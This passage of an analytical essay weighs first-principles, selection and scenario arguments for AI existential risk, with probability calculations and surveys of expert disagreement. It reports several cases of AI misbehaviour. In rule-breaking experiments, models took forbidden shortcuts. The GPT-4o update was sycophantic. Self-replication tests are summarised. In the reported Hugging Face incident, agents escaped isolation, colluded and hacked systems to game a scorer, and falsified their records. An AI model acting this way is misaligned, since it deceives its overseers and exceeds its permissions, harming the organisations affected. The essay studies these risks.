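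The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and the other eight models took the shortcut in about 2% of their runs. Making the official procedure impossible raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

The first-principles argument predicts this pattern, since it implies that systems will seek resources or avoid shutdown when doing so helps them achieve their goals. But a clerk with a deadline and a broken form might also bend the rules, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the behaviour needn't involve any strategy against human interests. Moving another team's credits is also far less serious than taking over a government, and most runs didn't involve the shortcut even when there was no honest way to complete the task. Still, developers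 can't guarantee that every task they set will be possible.

### Selection for approval

Tests of individual models provide little evidence about the selection argument, which concerns which traits spread. A good example of selection is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users noticed that the new version praised terrible ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well in its standard tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

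Hendrycks predicted that selection would produce sycophancy, but Carlsmith's account of proxies explains the case just as well, since thumbs-up ratings served as a proxy for helpful answers. Both explanations apply, because the proxy shaped a single model during training and something closer to selection happened when OpenAI compared versions and chose the one that users preferred.

The withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich's view that people still control which systems survive. But flattery is easy to spot, because users can post examples of it. They would have had much more trouble noticing a model that subtly favoured whatever kept them talking. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers. Hendrycks had suggested that people's attachment to a system might protect it from removal. GPT-4o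 gained that protection without having to plan anything, though OpenAI remained free to retire it later. None of this threatened human control of the future, but it showed that customers can make a company hesitate to switch a model off.

### The ability to spread

AI systems would also have to copy themselves without human help to form an ecosystem that nobody controls. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 test, RepliBench, has 86 tasks covering four parts of this ability: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running. Models could do many of the tasks, but they had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute later reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in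 2025.

That is fast progress, but the institute added that attempts at self-replication would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and that it had seen no model try spontaneously. High scores on separate tasks can also overstate a system's chance of completing all of them. A system with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. To replace itself, it would need to make about eight attempts, on average, before someone deleted it. With a 90% chance at each stage, it would need only one or two, so even modest improvements could greatly affect whether a population of copies grew or died out.

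These tests measure whether AI systems could spread, but not which traits would spread with them. They also provide no evidence that people would lose control of the copies. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that losing control would depend partly on whether the systems could recover from failures without human help, which is harder than making one copy. The results are therefore relevant to the selection argument and to stories like Sable's, but they establish only one of the conditions each requires.

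### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol.

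METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate for six days.

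The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. The evaluation's designers had accidentally made many of their tasks impossible, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some also falsified parts of their own records. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated reason for tampering with the records was always to fool the scorer, not human readers.

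This is the clearest example yet of what the first-principles argument predicts. Nobody asked the agents to gain access to another company's computers, and they recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but access was useful for getting a good score. Carlsmith defines power-seeking as an AI system's efforts to gain and keep power in ways that its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. The attack appears to fit this definition, at least over a few days and within computer networks. Hadshar's statement that there are no public examples of misaligned power-seeking is therefore out of date.

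A more modest explanation is that OpenAI told models that were very good at hacking to hack, relaxed their restrictions and gave many of them impossible tasks. That explains why the incident took the form of a cyberattack, and it matches the finding in *Instrumental Choices* that models break rules most often when they have no honest way to complete the task. This explanation is largely compatible with instrumental convergence, since it identifies the conditions in which instrumental convergence appears. It also means that we can't use the incident to estimate how often similar models would misbehave in ordinary work.

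How often agents misbehaved in the experiments seems to have depended less on differences between them than on whether they discovered what the others were doing. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and probably no more than about 6% of them found the shared message board. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, though at least one judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

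Some agents volunteered for experiments that would help the others but probably ruin their own chances, which fits neither a survival instinct nor a simple desire to pass. This resembles the cooperation between copies that Hendrycks expected from kin selection. But many of the agents already believed that the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose, and others deliberately recruited agents that were almost out of time. Training to be helpful could also have led them to help their peers. To attribute this behavior to selection, we would need evidence that helpful groups had done better in earlier rounds and that OpenAI had trained later models on the results.

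The incident is also relevant to the scenarios. Like the copies of Sable, the agents cooperated in secret and broke into computers they had no permission to use. They divided the work among themselves and achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have. Unlike Agent-4, they reasoned in words that investigators could read. They misunderstood the scorer, broke some of their own equipment and sometimes got into conflicts. The incident shows that AI systems can organise an unauthorised attack, but nothing in the transcripts resembles a plan to gain control of society.

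The agents partly met one of RAND's four requirements for extinction: they showed some ability to deceive, though they directed it at a piece of software. They had no objective of killing anyone, controlled no vital physical systems and couldn't keep going by themselves. Many runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine, and activity on the board fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. OpenAI says the break-in to its own systems continued after that.

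METR's account has important limitations. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact the report, though METR says any redactions that mattered to its conclusions are marked. The investigation covered only seven questions, which METR and OpenAI had agreed on. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They acknowledge that their need for good relations with AI companies affected some of their judgements about what to write, though they stand by their conclusions.

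The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, which is the most important question for all three arguments. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If those agents earned higher scores, training may have rewarded the behaviour, and the flaw would lie in a process that developers can change. If the behaviour appeared without that reward, it would be much stronger evidence that capable systems tend to act this way by default. According to The Decoder, METR says that to find out, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of that data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

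## Where the three arguments support each other and where they conflict

If OpenAI's training rewarded agents for using unauthorised message boards, the attack on Hugging Face was partly a product of selection. If the agents worked out for themselves that breaking in would help them pass, they behaved more like Omohundro's chess robot. Many people treat these as two descriptions of one danger. Hendrycks treats them as rival theories. In an appendix to his paper, he contrasts his evolutionary view with the view that "Unreliable Training Causes Misalignment", and these are his main points:

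| Question | Misaligned-optimiser view | Hendrycks's evolutionary view |
|---|---|---|
| What is an advanced AI agent like? | An optimiser | A living thing or an invasive species |
| Which AI systems matter? | The one in the leading laboratory's server room | Many systems acting in the world |
| Does AI intend to harm people? | It intends to disempower humanity | It can be selfish with or without intent |
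| What does it tend to gain? | Power, because of instrumental convergence | Whatever raises its fitness |
| How far does it take its objective? | To the extreme | Less far, since extremes can reduce fitness |
| How do people lose? | An AI gets loose and suddenly wipes them out | They gradually become a second-class species |
| How much misalignment is fatal? | Any amount | Some misalignment is inevitable |
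| What would make people safe? | One airtight solution to alignment | Many social and technical measures |

Hendrycks wrote both columns. The left one describes Carlsmith's view poorly, because Carlsmith allows for many AI systems and for misalignment that people manage to contain. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares much better.

Hendrycks objects mainly that the older view depends on something going wrong in training, which he considers a fragile basis for a prediction. He thinks the Lewontin conditions guarantee that selection will distort the AI population, and that only the degree is uncertain. But people disagree mostly about the degree, since a population can meet those conditions and still become safer.

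### One dominant system or many competitors

The first-principles argument in its classic form and the selection argument describe different futures. A system with a decisive advantage over everyone else has no serious competitors, so selection among rivals largely stops. If many systems of similar ability instead keep one another in check, none of them can remake the world to suit its own goals.

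Someone who doesn't know which future to expect can still count both. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one system comes to dominate, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a 60% chance that many systems compete, with a 30% risk. The total risk is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 26%.

It would be a mistake to combine the most frightening features of the futures these arguments describe, because an AI can't easily be both too powerful for anything to oppose and the product of long competition among equals.

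The two views also conflict over goals. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would do badly against rivals without its "senseless obsessions", because every paperclip uses up resources that they would spend on growth. This is a good objection if the AI is impatient, but a patient one would put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left. Until then it would behave like a system that cared only about growth, and selection can't remove a goal that makes no difference to behaviour. So competition might eliminate impatient AIs without eliminating strange long-term goals.

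Selfish behaviour, in Hendrycks's sense, does not always involve gaining power or staying alive. He points out that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators, and that a worker bee dies defending relatives that share her genes. An AI might similarly do best by giving resources to new systems like itself, or by sacrificing itself for them. A test only for resistance to shutdown would miss a design that spread because its copies passed on what they had learned and then shut down without resisting.

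The conflict over speed is less serious, because a gradual change can prepare for a sudden one. In *AI 2027*, officials hand over authority for several years before the AI kills anyone. The more important disagreement concerns whether a few well-aligned systems would be enough. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 90% chance of aligning their AI. If the first to build a superintelligence gains lasting control over the others, the chance that this controlling system is aligned is 90%. If all ten remain in competition and a single misaligned system would eventually displace the rest, all of them have to succeed, and the chance is only

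0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

That second figure is too pessimistic if nine aligned systems could restrain the tenth, as honest citizens and their police restrain criminals. Hendrycks would reply that less scrupulous systems have more options. Those extra options matter less if someone punishes rule-breaking. The aligned systems could work with governments to do so, and they would start with far more resources than the tenth.

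### How the arguments can fill one another's gaps

The first-principles argument does not easily explain why training, as opposed to a random draw, would produce agents with dangerous long-term goals. Competition is one possible explanation. Companies want AI that can run long projects without help, so they may keep the systems that persist, plan ahead and find ways around obstacles, including safeguards.

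Suppose someone thinks that flawed training has a 40% chance of producing power-seeking agents, and that if it doesn't, competition has a 50% chance of producing them later. The chance that such agents appear is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

The selection argument supports the first-principles argument here because it gives a second way for the same premise to be true. The strength of that support depends on the 50% figure, and Hendrycks's examples of elephants and bees are a reason not to take that figure for granted.

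The first-principles argument can also support the selection argument. Even if people have domesticated AI, as Boudry and Friederich argue, a capable agent with a reason to avoid correction could escape their control. But the selection argument then loses one of its main attractions, which is that it works even if AI systems have no plans. A reader who finds the chess robot implausible will find this version of the selection argument implausible for the same reason.

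Scenarios supply physical steps that both general arguments leave out, such as the building of robot factories in *AI 2027*. Adding a step doesn't always make the conclusion more likely, because the claim that AI will somehow take control already covers every way of doing it. A step matters most to a reader who suspected that AI had no way to take control. The general arguments, in turn, give a reason to think that an AI would want to take control or that competition would push people aside, which scenarios can't do by adding detail.

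Combining the arguments makes it easy to dodge objections by switching between them. When a critic doubts that one AI could suddenly overpower everyone, a defender can reply that the loss of control might be gradual. When the critic answers that people would notice a gradual loss and react, the defender can go back to the sudden takeover. These replies are legitimate if each version has its own probability, but not if the defender abandons a version under pressure and stays just as confident as before.

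### Why three arguments are not three independent pieces of evidence

Grace and Young (2024) warn in a footnote to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that the arguments they list often don't use independent evidence or point to independent scenarios, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. Hearing three arguments for the same conclusion therefore shouldn't make a reader three times as sure of it. An argument can also depend on others. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* lists the intelligence explosion among the reasons to think that the risk is larger if it exists at all, so it adds nothing for a reader who sees no other reason to expect a risk.

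A shared premise limits what any number of arguments can establish. Suppose that all three arguments require AI to exceed people at the activities that confer power, and that this has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose also that if it does happen, each argument describes a route that has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each argument on its own then gives a risk of 15%. If the routes are independent of one another once the shared premise is true, the total risk is

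0.5 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 33%.

Treating the three 15% risks as completely independent would give 39% instead. The error grows with the number of arguments. For ten 15% risks, the correct total is 49%, but assuming complete independence gives 80%. More arguments can't raise the correct total above 50%, because in half of cases AI never becomes capable enough for any of them to apply.

The routes may also depend on one another in other ways, even when the shared premise is true:

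| How the three routes are related if the shared premise is true | Total risk |
|---|---|
| They are the same route under three descriptions | 15% |
| They are independent | 33% |
| They are different routes, and no two can happen together | 45% |

The three arguments seem to be partly independent and partly reliant on a shared premise. *AI 2027* mostly illustrates the first-principles argument, so it should largely count as the same route, whereas the Production Web, in which automated companies gradually stop needing people, is closer to a separate one. Completely refuting one of three independent arguments reduces the total only from 33% to about 26%, but refuting a premise that all three share reduces it to zero.

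The arguments can also share evidence. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to all three, so it would be easy to count it three times. Suppose someone first estimates the risk at 20%, or odds of one to four, and thinks the attack was twice as likely to happen if the danger is real as if it isn't. The attack should double the odds to one to two, a risk of 33%. Doubling them once for each argument would wrongly raise them to two to one, a risk of 67%.

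### Which arguments change people's minds

Grace and Young's list of ten arguments includes a short version of the first-principles argument, under "competent non-aligned agents", and a very short version of the selection argument, under "multi-agent dynamics". Grace and Young invited readers to vote on which arguments were compelling. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that the poll did not distinguish between thinking a catastrophe is possible and thinking it is likely. This is a serious flaw, because a reader could accept that an argument shows a catastrophe is possible but reject it as a reason to think one is likely.

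*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) also describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument and then estimated again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them.

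The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems getting out of control, such as people misusing new power, dangerous inventions and events moving too fast. Arguments about hostile or superior AI agents came next. Multi-agent dynamics was among the weakest, and the appeal to expert opinion raised estimates least. But Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it did little to raise their estimates.

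The ranking is therefore weak evidence. If the 500 people were divided evenly, about 45 read each argument, and the overall percentages would mean that about nine of them moved up and seven moved down. A couple of distracted respondents could change an argument's place. Two sentences about competition also aren't a fair test of Hendrycks's case. The clearest lesson is that seeing the other side can matter more than which argument people read.

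Longer exposure seems to have a larger effect, at least on people who are new to the subject. An early online experiment, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), found that reading essays on AI risk raised people's concern by half a point on a ten-point scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%.

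Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Two people are far too few to show that the argument works only on the uninformed. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, and one of the people running the survey was the speaker. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out one of the main reasons for optimism.

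### Why informed people still disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from not knowing the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that its users could always turn off, while people in the other saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those least concerned about AI risk tended to know the least about such ideas.

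This doesn't show that learning the ideas makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

A more intensive study suggests that better information wouldn't settle the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the two sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25%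 to 20% among the concerned and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what would follow. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

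Concerned participants also gave more weight than sceptics did to theories with several logical steps, like the first-principles and selection arguments. Sceptics doubted that such theories were much use for forecasting, but expected to change their minds if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

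The Hugging Face attack is the kind of evidence those sceptics asked for, though many of them may remain unconvinced because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. The study was small, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the concerned participants. Its two groups were rather unusual, so the study doesn't show how experts in general reason.

Knowing which group forecasts better would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined predictions that 169 people made in an earlier contest in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions due in 2030 should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different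 views about existential risk. For now, forecasting records give no clear reason to side with either group.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in public statements. They used three AI models to extract arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the basic disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values.

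The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, including AI assistants that protect their users. Yampolskiy isn't reassured by such countermeasures, because he thinks a single failure would be final. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the main disagreement in the wider debate is whether AI's makers design it and can predict what it does, or whether its abilities and failures emerge in ways they can't foresee.

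The first-principles and selection arguments are less independent than they look. Besides sharing a premise about capability, both require important traits to emerge without anyone wanting them, whether from training or from competition. Optimists on the podcast sometimes argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people designed it instead of leaving it to evolve, and that reply counts against both arguments.

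The findings come from guests chosen by the host of a single podcast. The comparisons are mostly between people who never debated each other and might have cleared up some differences if they had. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the summaries are reliable but doesn't address the choice of guests. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues used a quite different method and also traced the disagreement mainly to expectations about how AI and society would behave.

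### What each argument implies for prevention

Each argument directs attention to a different place to intervene:

| Argument | What to change | Example of a measure | What the measure could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-principles | The goals of each powerful system | Train a system to accept correction, and test this before giving it authority | Obedient systems that together push people aside |
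| Selection | What people copy and how firms compete | Make owners pay for harm to outsiders, so that harmful designs become unprofitable | One system that gains control before competition matters |
| Scenario | Particular steps towards catastrophe | Stop laboratories from making dangerous organisms to order | Routes that nobody has described |

The division isn't strict, since the artificial conscience Hendrycks suggests would act on individual agents, not on the competition between them. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly in thinking that no single technical solution would be enough, because a company can choose not to use it.

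Some measures that reduce one danger make another worse. Reducing ten competing AI companies to one would ease the pressure to cut corners and, in the earlier example, leave one system to align instead of ten. The government does roughly this in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But having only one company would also put its system, and the few people in charge of it, in a position to dominate everyone else. Spreading capable AI among many owners makes it harder for any one system to take over, but it gives natural selection more variants to act on and makes their copying harder to control.

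Measures aimed at a shared premise avoid this trade-off. In the calculation that gave a total risk of 33%, reducing the chance of the shared premise from 50% to 40% would lower the total to 26%, about as much as eliminating one of the three routes. If the shared premise is that AI comes to exceed people at research, persuasion and other activities that confer power, making it less likely means limiting or delaying those abilities. People want AI to have most of these abilities, so this is likely to be the most expensive kind of prevention and the kind companies resist most.
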